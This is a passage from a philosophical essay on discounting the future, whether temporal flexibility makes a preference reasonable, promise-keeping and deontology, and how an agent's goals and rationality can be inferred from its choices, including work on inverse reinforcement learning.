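Callender's reconciliation is limited. Owen values every dollar equally when it arrives, yet he takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which is exactly the preference for a smaller present good that Sidgwick condemned. Callender admits that a stricter kind of neutrality would rule out all discounting. In one way, consistency makes Owen's position harder to defend, because he now prefers earlier dates to later ones however near they are to him at the moment, much as Garfield prefers Tuesdays to Mondays.

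### How much the arguments prove

Podgorski surveys the arguments on both sides and finds serious weaknesses in most of them. None shows that rationality requires near bias or future bias, and the case against both depends largely on whether basic preferences need reasons. Podgorski leaves aside arguments that rest only on intuitions about cases, but suggests that those may turn out to be the best we have.

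Podgorski proposes one new argument against non-exponential near bias. Someone with such a bias may be committed to endorsing the same bias in herself later, and it may be irrational to endorse, all at once, a set of preferences that a trader could exploit. This argument would not condemn everyone whose tastes change, because a young man can regard his future tastes as a mistake. But it is unclear what "endorsing" means here. It can't mean wanting to have the bias later, because a woman who cares most about today, and equally about all later days, should want to be neutral next year. She will then be more likely to do what she now prefers.

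Podgorski also thinks *present* bias is easier to defend than near bias or future bias. On several theories of time, only present pleasures and pains are actually being felt, which might be a reason to care about them more. But present bias would not justify the preferences of the smoker who would refuse a cigarette if the illness were due next month. It would let her give extra weight to the pleasure of smoking now, but she would have to give equal weight to illness next month and illness in forty years, since both are in the future.

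She could still say that caring less about distant things is one of her basic preferences, and a Humean would have to accept that. Anyone who thinks the man who ignores agony on Tuesdays is overlooking a reason should say the same about her, because an illness at seventy will be as bad, when it comes, as one next month.

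## Whether trading short-term for long-term fulfilment makes a preference reasonable

One proposed test is neutral between Hume and Parfit. The smoker decides what she values and how steeply she discounts the future. The test requires only temporal flexibility, meaning that she would give up some of what she values now for enough of it later.

### The proposal and its formula

On this proposal, a value is reasonable if its holder would accept a loss L of its fulfilment now, in return for a gain G at delay t, whenever

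D(t) × G > L

Here D(t) is her discount weight for that delay, as before. Suppose the smoker has a bad knee. An operation would put her on crutches for a month, and she would lose 10 units of health, but a year from now she would gain 15. If she discounts a year's delay by 10 per cent, the gain is worth 13.5 units to her today, so she should have the operation. If the gain were only 11, it would be worth 9.9 today, and she could refuse. Her concern for her health passes the test if she would accept every trade in which the discounted gain is larger than the loss.

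The loss and the gain have to belong to the same value, so nobody has to say how many cigarettes a year of health is worth. But the test therefore doesn't directly judge how the smoker ranks one value against another. She might be willing to have the knee operation, and also to skip a stale cigarette now for a fresh packet this evening. Her concern for health and her liking for cigarettes would then both pass the test, even if she put cigarettes far above health.

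To apply the test to her choice between them, we have to treat both as parts of a single total, such as how far she gets what she wants overall. Suppose a year of smoking adds 10 units to that total now, and giving it up would add 40 units forty years later. If she discounts the later gain by 1 per cent for each year of delay, it is worth 26.8 units today and she should stop. If she discounts it by 10 per cent a year, it is worth 0.6 and she can carry on.

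No well-known work seems to defend the test in exactly this form, though several philosophers have held related views.

### Elster on waiting

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster makes the most similar claim in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He compares human choice with natural selection, in which a mutation spreads if the first organism to carry it leaves more descendants, and otherwise dies out. Evolution therefore cannot do two things that people do all the time.

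One is *waiting*, which means turning down something good to take something better later. Suppose a protein has three possible forms, A, B and C, where A is the worst and C is the best. Mutations can turn A into B or into C, but can't turn B into C. If B appears first, it spreads, and the protein can then no longer reach C. A breeder who understood this would have rejected B and waited for C.

The other is an *indirect strategy*, which means accepting something bad to get something very good later. Suppose now that B is worse than A, C is better than both, and the only route from A to C goes through B. B dies out whenever it appears, so the organism never reaches C.

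Elster calls waiting and indirect strategies crucial features of human choice. His example of waiting is the patent system, which slows the spread of inventions so that there will be more inventions to spread. His example of an indirect strategy is investment, where we take one step backwards in order to take two steps forwards. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who compared appetite to a stone that falls by the straightest path towards the centre of the earth and breaks on the rocks below. With a mind and some means of turning aside, the stone could have gone round them. Leibniz thought appetite leads us only to the nearest pleasure, and that we need reason and will to reach happiness.

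Elster also insists that investment means giving up something now to get more of *the same thing* later. Biologists' "parental investment" doesn't fit this definition when a parent wears itself out for its young, because the parent gives up its own survival for something different, more descendants. A generation would be investing in the strict sense if it had fewer offspring than it could in order to have more grandchildren. The temporal flexibility test has the same restriction, since it compares health with health.

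However, Elster was describing a capacity and using it to explain why biology is a poor model for social science. He didn't claim that a particular value is reasonable if its holder would wait for more of it, and his definitions of waiting and indirect strategies don't mention discounting.

Another related idea is responsibility to oneself, which Rawls (1999) describes in *A Theory of Justice*. On this view, a person should plan so that she can affirm the plan at every stage of her life, and so that her later self has no complaint against her earlier one. According to Rawls, someone who cared no more about how he would later view his actions than about the affairs of strangers would fail to see himself as "one enduring individual". This is more demanding than temporal flexibility, because Rawls doesn't allow discounting for time alone.

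### Three claims the test might support

The claim that flexibility makes a preference reasonable could mean several things. If the smoker would accept the knee operation and every similar trade, we might conclude any of the following about her.

| Kind of claim | What it would mean for the smoker |
|---|---|
| Her value is reason-apt | It makes sense to ask whether her concern for her health is reasonable |
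| Her value is reasonable | Her concern for her health meets the standard |
| She is a rational agent | She is rational as a whole person, not only in this concern |

The easiest claim to believe is that her value is reason-apt, since someone who compares a month on crutches with years of easy walking seems to be treating facts about her knee as reasons. The formula is supposed to show the stronger claim that her value is reasonable. Even if it did, she might not be a rational agent, because she could also have circular preferences about her evenings out, as Nadia did.

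Elster's claim about waiting doesn't establish any of the three. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, quotes him as saying that "intentional analysis does not presuppose a rational actor". People can act on intentions that make no sense, such as trying to become spontaneous by an effort of will. A shy man who gives up parties for a year to practise being spontaneous is capable of waiting, but his aim is self-defeating.

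Mongin also explains Elster's distinction between a "thin" theory of rationality, which requires only consistency, and a "broad" one, which requires beliefs and desires themselves to be rational. The formula compares a person's trades with her own discount function, so it belongs to the thin theory. The claim that her value is *reasonable* belongs to the broad theory and needs a further argument.

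### Why the test is attractive

The test seems to separate cravings from values. A smoker craves a cigarette now, and an offer of three next month would not satisfy that craving. A student who wants to be a surgeon might turn down a post that would let her operate this year, because two more years of training would let her do far more operations later. Her ambition covers her whole career, so a later success can make up for an earlier sacrifice.

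The test also separates them without requiring anyone to say what is worth wanting. A woman devoted to stamps and a woman devoted to curing malaria can both pass. A Humean could use it as easily as Parfit could, and two people who disagree about the value of health could still agree about whether the smoker is flexible.

Appetites complicate this test because people also put off satisfying them for the sake of greater satisfaction later. A guest may skip lunch to enjoy a banquet, and a smoker may save her last cigarette until after dinner. It would be odd to conclude that hunger and nicotine cravings are therefore reasonable. The guest's hunger at three o'clock is no weaker because there will be a banquet at eight. He is willing to postpone the enjoyment of food, which is a lasting concern of his and different from the hunger. This answer works, but we have to distinguish the appetite from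 the concern before we apply the test.

### How the discount can empty the test

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo could each give up 10 units of health now for a larger amount in ten years. They all discount exponentially, but at different rates.

| Person | Weight kept each year | Weight at ten years | Gain needed to make up for a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.95 | 0.599 | 16.7 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.349 | 28.7 |
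| Cleo | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 10,240 |

All three technically pass, since each would accept the loss for a gain above the figure in the last column. But if perfect health counts as 100 on this scale, no possible gain would be large enough for Cleo. She could turn down every real chance of better health in ten years and still count as temporally flexible.

A further problem is that we would normally work out Cleo's discount function from the trades she is willing to make. If she refuses a gain of 10,200 and accepts one of 10,300, we conclude that she gives a delay of ten years a weight of about 0.00098. But then she trivially accepts a trade whenever D(t) × G is greater than L, because we chose D(t) to make that true. Even a person who would refuse every future gain can pass the test. Her discount function is zero at every delay, so D(t) × G is never greater than the loss and she never has to accept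 a trade.

We could add that D(t) must be above zero. That would rule out the person who refuses every gain, but nobody else.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), a paper about how an artificial general intelligence might behave, shows that economists accept a similar result. By their definition, an agent is rational if it can compare any two options, its preferences are transitive, it ranks each option at least as high as itself, and it does what it most prefers. How it discounts the future is part of its preferences, so an agent that discounts steeply can be as rational as a patient one. Economists may be content with this because they mainly want to predict behaviour, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped the test would tell us whether Cleo is being reasonable.

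The formula has slightly more content if D(t) may depend only on the length of the delay. Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, would then fail the test. On Sunday he would put up with a little pain to avoid a lot on Monday, but on Monday he would put up with none to avoid a lot on Tuesday, so no single weight for a one-day delay fits him. But a tenant who cares about his garden only until his lease ends would also fail. He would plant a hedge that will look its best in five years if he had six years left on the lease, but not if he had four. His attitude seems sensible, so failing this version of the test doesn't prove that a preference is unreasonable.

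### Patient pursuit of pointless ends

If the discount function is an ordinary one, passing the test might seem to mean something. But people can be patient about almost anything.

Rawls imagines an intelligent man who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Suppose he has nearly run out of grass. He can spend today counting the last 3,000 blades before the park's gardeners dig them up, or he can spend it sowing a new lawn, which will give him 20,000 blades to count next summer. If he discounts those by 10 per cent for the year's delay, they are worth 18,000 blades to him now, so he sows the lawn. His love of counting passes the test, because he gives up some fulfilment now for more of it later.

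Most people would say that the grass-counter's patience makes him better at his pursuit, but that the pursuit is still odd. But a defender of the test can appeal to Rawls, who accepts that counting grass is good for this man and that a rational plan for his life would centre on it. Rawls uses the example to show that his definition of a person's good doesn't depend on the Aristotelian Principle, which says that people generally enjoy an activity more when it uses more of their abilities and is more complex. Rawls would still be surprised to meet such a man, and suggests that we would look for other explanations, such as that he counts grass because he is afraid of people.

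However, Rawls's verdict depends on conditions that the flexibility test leaves out: the man enjoys counting grass, he can't enjoy anything else, and nobody can feasibly change this. Suppose instead that he would love music and company if he tried them, but he avoids finding out. He would still pass the flexibility test, because he would still give up counting grass today to count a larger lawn later. But Rawls defines a rational plan as the one a person would choose if he knew all the facts and imagined them properly, and this man would then no longer choose a plan centred on grass.

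Fogal and Worsnip's Talia is an even clearer case, because she gets no great pleasure from counting. If she bought a notebook for her running total and sowed a second lawn, she would no longer be incoherent, but her project would be just as pointless. Street's Caligula could likewise postpone one act of cruelty so that he could commit ten later, and his preference for cruelty would be no more reasonable.

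These cases won't move a Humean, but Rawls has another example that should trouble Humeans too. Trying to prove that π is an algebraic number is pointless, because mathematicians know that it isn't one. Someone who doesn't know this might turn down easy results this year to complete the proof in ten years. He would pass the test because he would accept any trade that satisfied the formula, even though the gain he is waiting for can never come. As Rawls says, he would lose the aim once he saw that it was impossible. Flexibility can't be enough to make an aim reasonable if the person would lose the aim on learning one fact about it.

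### Promises and other values that people honour

By this test, some reasonable people also seem to be unreasonable. Ines has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. She has taken on too much, and she knows that unless she spends Saturday reorganizing her diary, she will break five equally important promises next month. She values keeping her word. Breaking Saturday's promise would lose one unit of that value now and save five units later, and even if she gives next month a weight of only 0.9, the gain is worth 4.5. Ines helps her friend anyway, so by the test her concern for keeping promises is unreasonable.

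The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes between promoting a value, which means bringing about as much of it as possible, and honouring it, which means acting in accordance with it oneself, even if that means there will be less of it overall. A pacifist who refuses to fight in a short war that would prevent a long one honours peace but doesn't promote it. Ines honours promise-keeping, whereas the formula is based on the assumption that all values are to be promoted.

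Some philosophers suspect that honouring a value in this way is itself irrational. Hogan (2010), in *Deontology, Rationality, and Agent-Centered Restrictions*, sets out the charge using a definition from Samuel Scheffler. An agent-centred restriction is a rule that it is sometimes wrong to break even when breaking it would minimise violations of that same rule and make no other moral difference. Deontological theories of ethics, which hold that some kinds of act are wrong even when they have better results, include such restrictions. Critics say that such a theory is inconsistent, because if violations are so objectionable, it should require us to minimise them. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, argues that attempts to answer the critics have failed because they don't clearly separate two puzzles, one of which is about rationality.

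The charge that Ines is irrational relies on the idea that anyone who objects to broken promises must want to minimize them. Ines rejects that idea, and the flexibility test depends on it, so the test isn't independent evidence against her.

The usual defence of constraints is that they are relative to the agent. Each of us has a reason not to kill, which is different from a reason to minimise killings. This would explain why Ines shouldn't break her promise in order to stop five *other* people from breaking theirs. But Ines herself would break all five promises next month, so the defence doesn't cover her case. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, makes the same point about killing. If constraints are only relative to the agent, that doesn't settle whether someone may kill one person now to prevent herself from killing five.

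One response is that people may break a constraint if doing so minimizes their own violations of it. Johnson rejects this and argues that constraints are relative to the time as well as to the agent. Applied to promises, this would mean that on Saturday Ines should be concerned with what she is doing on Saturday. Her promises for next month will bind her just as much when they fall due, but she may not break her promise to her friend now so that she breaks fewer promises overall.

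The length of the delay makes no difference to Ines, so her refusal is not a moral version of bias towards the present, though it may look like one. She would refuse just as firmly if the five promises were due an hour after the first, and she doesn't think keeping today's promise is more valuable than keeping one next month. The smoker, by contrast, would give up her cigarette if the illness were close enough.

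Not everyone who honours a value refuses every trade. In another article, Johnson discusses moderate deontologists, who think a constraint may be broken once enough is at stake. They would forbid killing a healthy person to save five dying patients, but they find it implausible that killing one bystander to save millions is wrong. A moderate Ines might break one promise to keep a thousand. We could make the formula fit her by setting D(t) at 0.001, but we would have to use that weight whether the delay was an hour or a year. She would then look extremely short-sighted, even if she has saved carefully for her old age since she was twenty.

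A better reply for the defender of the test is that it concerns Ines's preferences, not her actions. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, a summary of a paper on a new paradox of deontology, distinguishes "quiet" from "robust" deontology as rival answers to how we should feel about rights violations that make things better overall. Ines might refuse to break her promise yet secretly hope to sleep through her alarm, so that the diary gets sorted out. Her preference would then be flexible even though her conduct isn't. Some conscientious people probably feel this way. But others would be dismayed to have overslept, even knowing about the five promises, and it seems harsh to call their concern for their word unreasonable for that reason.

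### People who have no later

A woman in a hospice has a few hours to live and wants to speak to her son. She can't put off the call in exchange for more time with him next year. If the test covers only trades she could really make, she has none to refuse, so her wish passes automatically. But any whim she might have that afternoon, such as a wish to count the ceiling tiles, passes for the same reason, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

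A dying woman's wish to call her son and say goodbye seems reasonable because of what the conversation would mean to them both. We don't need to imagine a longer life for her to see this. If she had another year, she might happily postpone this call for several longer ones, but that would be a different wish, because she wouldn't want to say goodbye if she weren't dying.

The problem also arises for people who aren't dying. A father who wants to be at his daughter's wedding on Saturday may have many years ahead of him, but no later event would give him more of the same thing. He isn't being short-sighted if he refuses to miss the wedding for any number of later family parties. The test works best for things like health, money and skill, where people can give up some now to have more later.

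### Long-term preferences that belong to other people

A reader of *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences*, the therapist's post on LessWrong, doubted for a different reason that being rational means doing only what one endorses in the long term. The reader warned that many long-term preferences are really about looking good to others, and ignore whatever is good about the short-term choices that people disapprove of. A cigarette can give a smoker a feeling of being in control, a break from work and some company. She could reasonably decide that the harms outweigh these benefits. But her long-term preference not to smoke may be little more than a belief that smoking is uncool and that people will scold her if she defends it.

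The reader suggested that a smoker who also wants to be healthy benefits from keeping both preferences. Her craving keeps her smoking, while her wish to be healthy leads her to make visible attempts to stop, which spare her some disapproval. The reader accepted that there are also medical reasons to stop, but suspected that quite a few people who say they care about health mostly care about their standing with others.

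Deference to others is a problem for the flexibility test because it can make people very flexible. A young man who has never wanted to be a lawyer, but studies law for six years to please his parents, gives up a great deal for a distant reward. He might score higher on the test than anyone in his class, and his deference might be mistaken for ambition.

We can often find out what such a person really values by changing the trade. If the smoker would stop for the sake of her health at seventy, but not if her friends would never know, then she is willing to wait mainly for their approval. Her wish for approval may well pass the test, but the test doesn't show that the preference she says she has is her own. According to Mongin, Elster also thought that more than consistency matters here, and discussed what makes preferences autonomous in his later book *Sour Grapes*.

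Deference isn't always a fault, though. A smoker who knows nothing about lungs and stops because she trusts her doctor has good reason to rely on the doctor's judgement. The objection is strongest against people who adopt a long-term preference without any idea of what is supposed to be good about it.

### Limiting the discount

One way to repair the test is to allow only moderate discounting. If people had to give each year's fulfilment at least 90 per cent of the weight they give the previous year's, Ada and Ben would pass and Cleo would fail.

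Something like this seems necessary if the test is to catch people who harm themselves consistently. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2* observes that to show somebody is irrational, we would have to compare her with an agent who is both consistent and "suitably patient". That is right, but we would then have to decide how much patience is suitable. If the limit is 0.9, Ben is reasonable to demand a gain of 28.7 in ten years, but a woman who keeps 89 per cent of a gain's value for each year of delay is unreasonable to demand 32.1. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in patience decides whether a preference is reasonable.

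The only limit on discounting the future that doesn't look arbitrary is to allow none, except for risk. The economists Rizzo and Whitman object to this in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Rizzo and Whitman Response Part 1*. Their grounds are close to Parfit's point about connectedness, and they compare discounting a distant self's welfare to discounting a stranger's.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that the standard version of this defence can justify only a kind of discounting that others could exploit. So even if Rizzo and Whitman are right that some discounting is permissible, their argument doesn't identify a safe rate to use as the limit.

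A Humean might prefer a limit that comes from the person herself. Suppose Cleo pays into a pension and would give up £10 now for £17 in ten years, after inflation. She evidently cares about what happens in ten years. If she still won't give up a little health now for a great deal of it later, we can ask her what the difference is. She may say, for example, that she wants to leave the money to her children. But if she has no answer, her steep discount for health may be a sign that she hasn't thought about it, and we can criticize her without choosing a rate for everyone. This seems the best version of the repair, although it gives us no grounds to criticize someone who discounts everything as steeply as Cleo discounts health.

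### Exempting the values that people honour

Restricting the test to promoted values would handle Ines's case. If she honours her promises, her refusal to trade one kept promise for five doesn't count against her, and we need another standard to judge whether her concern is reasonable.

But the restriction gives the smoker an easy excuse, because she could say that she *honours* the pleasures of the moment and so won't trade them for anything later. To reject this excuse, we need to know what honouring involves. Ines can explain that her friend is relying on her and that she gave her word, and next month's promises don't cancel these facts about Saturday's promise. The smoker would need a similar fact about this evening's cigarette. If she can say only that the cigarette is here and the illness is far away, she is discounting the future rather than honouring the present pleasure.

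Many values are also mixed. A scientist may refuse to falsify a result even if the resulting fame would let her prevent dozens of frauds, but spend years training students so that there will be more honest science in future. Her love of truth passes the test when she plans her teaching, but the test doesn't apply when she writes up an experiment. To decide which part of the value is at stake in each choice, we would have to ask what her reasons are.

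### Treating flexibility as evidence

It seems better to treat flexibility as one piece of evidence about the person than as what makes a value reasonable. Elster offers a model for this. He borrows Kant's notion of a regulative idea, a working assumption that we may make until someone shows otherwise. Biologists, for example, may assume that a feature of an organism has a function. Elster thinks we may likewise assume that people can pass over a small gain to reach a larger one, and that any failure to do so needs an explanation.

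Suppose the smoker turns down the knee operation. On the original proposal, her concern for her health is suspect. On Elster's approach, we should first look for an explanation. She may distrust the surgeon, or be unable to afford a month off work, or have promised to look after her sister's children. If we find no such explanation, we have some reason to think she cares less about her health than she says.

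Flexibility, treated as evidence, is mainly evidence about whether a value is open to reasons. To accept the operation, the smoker normally has to understand what her knee will be like in a year and let this influence what she wants today. Her willingness isn't conclusive, since some animals and small children can also wait for a larger reward. Refusing wouldn't show that her concern for her health is arational, just as Ines's refusal doesn't show that her concern for keeping her word is arational.

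Flexibility is much weaker evidence that a value is reasonable, because a man who sows a lawn so that he can count the blades of grass is as flexible as a student who trains to be a surgeon. It is also weak evidence that someone is a rational agent. Elster distinguishes the capacity to wait from its use on a particular occasion. A smoker who has planned her career and pension for decades may still light a cigarette this evening that she had good reason to refuse.

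The smoker's reason for making a trade therefore matters more than whether she would make it. If she says she wants the operation so that she can walk with her grandchildren, other people can assess that reason. The reason would be just as good if the operation worked overnight.

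## Inferring an agent's rationality from its choices

Tests of rationality apply to preferences, beliefs and plans, which nobody can see directly. An observer who sees someone light a cigarette or take a sum of money has to work out which attitudes led her to do it before he can judge whether they are reasonable. If he gets the attitudes wrong, he will probably misjudge how rational she is.

### Three explanations of one choice

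Suppose Mara takes $100 now instead of $110 tomorrow. She may discount exponentially and give tomorrow less than about 0.909 of the weight she gives today. She may not discount at all, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that tomorrow's money will never come, which makes the $110 worth $99 to her. Or she may discount hyperbolically, as Ellen did, and value the $110 at $91.70.

These explanations support different verdicts. If Mara discounts exponentially, she is very impatient but will keep to her plans. If she doubts the payment and has good evidence that the payer is unreliable, there is nothing wrong with her choice. If she discounts hyperbolically, she is likely to change her mind about later payments.

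Two further offers would distinguish the explanations. One is a choice, made today, between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. The other repeats the original choice but removes the doubt, for example by locking the $110 in a safe that will open for her tomorrow. Her answers would depend on the kind of risk she has in mind, so the table divides that explanation in two.

| Explanation | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 | $100 now or a guaranteed $110 tomorrow |
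|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounting, weight 0.9 per day | $100 | $100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, weight 1/(1 + 0.2t) | $110 | $100 |
| No discounting, 10% risk that any delayed payment fails | $110 | $110 |
| No discounting, 10% risk for each day of delay | $100 | $110 |

Telling the three cases apart takes more than one offer. The 30-day offer separates the two kinds of discounter. The guarantee separates either of them from someone who only doubts that the payment will come, just as it separated Sam, who discounted his gift, from Rosa, who might lose hers.

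Mara's choices on both offers can only distinguish between the explanations on the list. She may have a reason that isn't on it, such as owing a friend $100 today or doubting the guarantee as much as she doubted the promise. Experimenters face the same difficulty when a child takes one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two.

### Watching and intervening

The guarantee changes Mara's situation, which an observer who only watches can't do. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that watching is sometimes not enough, no matter how long the observer watches.

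They consider a person who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Suppose a machine pays out 40 per cent of the time, and the gambler notices every win but mistakes a quarter of her losses for wins. She will think she has won 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 55 per cent of the time. If she misperceives all the machines this way, she will behave exactly like an unbiased gambler whose machines really pay out at the rates she perceives, as long as both start with the same beliefs and choose by the same method. An observer who sees only which machines she plays therefore can't tell whether she is biased, though he could do better if he knew the true odds.

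An observer can detect some biases more easily by intervening. A gambler with confirmation bias dismisses losses on a machine she already trusts. If the observer makes that machine fail many times in a row, a gambler without this bias will abandon it, but the biased one will probably keep playing. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough for this test, given that the gambler was initially confident in the machine. The same test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on what she already believes.

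### A rational agent or her opposite

Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices over time usually assume that people maximize something. Many computer scientists make the same assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic against factors such as distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved the quality of routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But researchers can't test whether people are rational with a method that assumes they are. Even with that assumption, many different sets of goals can fit the same behaviour.

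Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without it. They describe a person by her goals, R, and her "planner", p, which is whatever turns those goals into behaviour, including all her skills and biases. Together these produce her behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

An observer who knows an agent's behaviour π completely must still infer its planner p and goals R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goals are compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goals are.

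A more disturbing possibility is that she has the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible. Let −R be R with every value reversed, and let −p be the planner that treats any goals as p would treat their opposites. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If p always picks the best option, −p always picks the worst. Suppose we think that Mara wants money, gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9 and chooses what is best for her. On the opposite reading, she wants to be without money and always does what is worst by her own standards. The $100 now is worth −100 to her and the $110 tomorrow is worth −99, so she ought to wait, but she takes the $100. The two readings imply the same choice here and in every other case she could face, including the 30-day offer and the guarantee. Asking her what she wants doesn't help if her answers are part of her behaviour, since someone who always defeats her own aims would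 lie about them whenever honesty would serve them.

Two more readings also fit everything Mara does.

| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Money, preferably soon | Takes the best option |
| Opposite | To be without money, especially soon | Takes the worst option |
| Empty | Nothing | Behaves as she does whatever her goals are |
| Circular | To do exactly what she does | Takes the best option |

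The strange readings can't be ruled out as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a reading's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs to the program for the ordinary reading turns it into the opposite one, so the two are about equally simple. The empty and circular readings are nearly as simple as any reading can be, because their programs only have to describe Mara's behaviour and add a line or two. The ordinary reading would be simpler in a programming language that had a one-character name for it, but inventing a language for that purpose would be cheating.

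Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the ordinary reading is more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to specify every bias a person has and how strong it is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people would have to include that difference. But this doesn't prove that a simpler account exists, since the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour might use her real goals and biases. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

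A friend who wants to help Mara has to choose between the two readings, because he should give her money on the ordinary one and take it away on the opposite one. One could object that the argument would apply equally to physics, since a physicist can also insert pairs of canceling minus signs into the laws of nature. But nobody needs to choose between the two versions of the physics, because they make the same predictions.

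Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what roughly rational choice looks like. They add that observation alone can't supply these assumptions, and compare this to Hume's view that what ought to be never follows from what is alone. Since people often agree about who is being irrational, they must already share some such assumptions.

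### What hyperbolic discounting leaves open

Even if we rule out the strange readings and know exactly how a person discounts, we may still not know what she wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, and the later benefits of exercise 30. She gives these steps weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than staying at home. Once she has joined, exercising is the immediate step and its benefits are the next, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and she would rather go home.

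Like the woman with her television episodes, she may be resolute, naive or sophisticated. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins but then goes home, and a sophisticated one doesn't join.

Even an observer who knows that she is naive and knows her discount function can't fully work out her goals. The second set of goals below, made up for illustration, produces the same behaviour.

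| | Original goals | Alternative goals |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Whole plan, with her discounting | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising rather than going home, once she has joined | −1 | −1 |
| Whole plan, without discounting | 13 | −2 |

With the alternative goals, she loves signing up for things and hates being at the gym, whatever she does there. She gains an extra 15 for joining and loses 30 at the next step, but she gives that step half the weight, so the two changes cancel out. She therefore joins and then goes home under either set of goals. The changes don't cancel out for someone who doesn't discount. That person should join and exercise under the original goals, but stay at home under the alternative ones.

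Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any situation with a limited number of steps. Someone's present behaviour leaves her goals too uncertain for an observer to predict what she would do if she discounted the next step differently. This holds even if she sometimes chooses at random and the observer can learn from how often she picks each option how much better one seems to her than another.

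This makes it harder to support the common criticism that impatience keeps people from getting what they really want. To say that of this woman, we have to know what she would do if she were patient, and we can't learn that by watching her join gyms and go home. We might learn it from a new situation. If a friend asked her to meet at the gym door and walk straight home, she would mind very much only if she had the alternative goals.

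### Allowing for bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A computer program that treats her lapses as random noise may predict her behaviour well and still get her values wrong. They therefore wrote a program that accounts for desires, beliefs and biases together.

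The program starts with a range of possible people, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how steeply they discount future rewards, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, and how randomly they choose. It calculates how likely each one would be to make the observed choices, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each person is, given those choices.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Unless she is choosing almost at random, the best explanation is that she prefers the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Her preference for the café can't be too strong, or she would have walked past the doughnuts. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on the way without knowing it was closed.

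The program's conclusion can also differ from a simple count of someone's choices. When a person went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by Beth's longer route, the program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. A version that left out time inconsistency gave the doughnut shop the higher probability. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this doesn't show that most people would agree with the program, but it does show that many people don't just count visits.

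This method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem only because its list of possible people doesn't include anyone who always seeks what is worst for her. Excluding such people is a sensible normative assumption, but it didn't come from the data. Evans and colleagues judged the program by whether it agreed with human observers, and say the field needs other standards. If everyone shares a mistaken assumption about what tempts people, a program with the same assumption could pass this test.

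Observers need assumptions to infer a person's preferences even if she is unbiased but still learning what is best for her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose mistakes become negligible on average in the long run. According to the paper, an observer can work out what she most prefers to do in each situation, but nothing general about how she ranks the other options. For example, if she quickly finds her favourite dish and orders it every day, we never learn how she ranks the rest of the menu.

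### Why interpreters assume some rationality

Many philosophers think the normative assumptions come from what it is to have beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can interpret someone only by assuming that she is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true. He called this the principle of charity, though he didn't think it was optional.

Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that having a belief depends on having related ones. We wouldn't credit someone with believing that there is a gun in a desk drawer unless we thought she also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that a desk is larger than its drawer. If we imagine removing these related beliefs one by one, it becomes less and less clear that she has any beliefs about guns. Similarly, we understand why a driver stepped on the brakes only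 if we take him to want to stop and to believe that braking will stop the car.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis also relied on charity. He thought we should credit a person with beliefs and desires that make sense of her behaviour, and with the ones she ought to have, given her evidence and upbringing. Daniel Dennett calls his version the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires.

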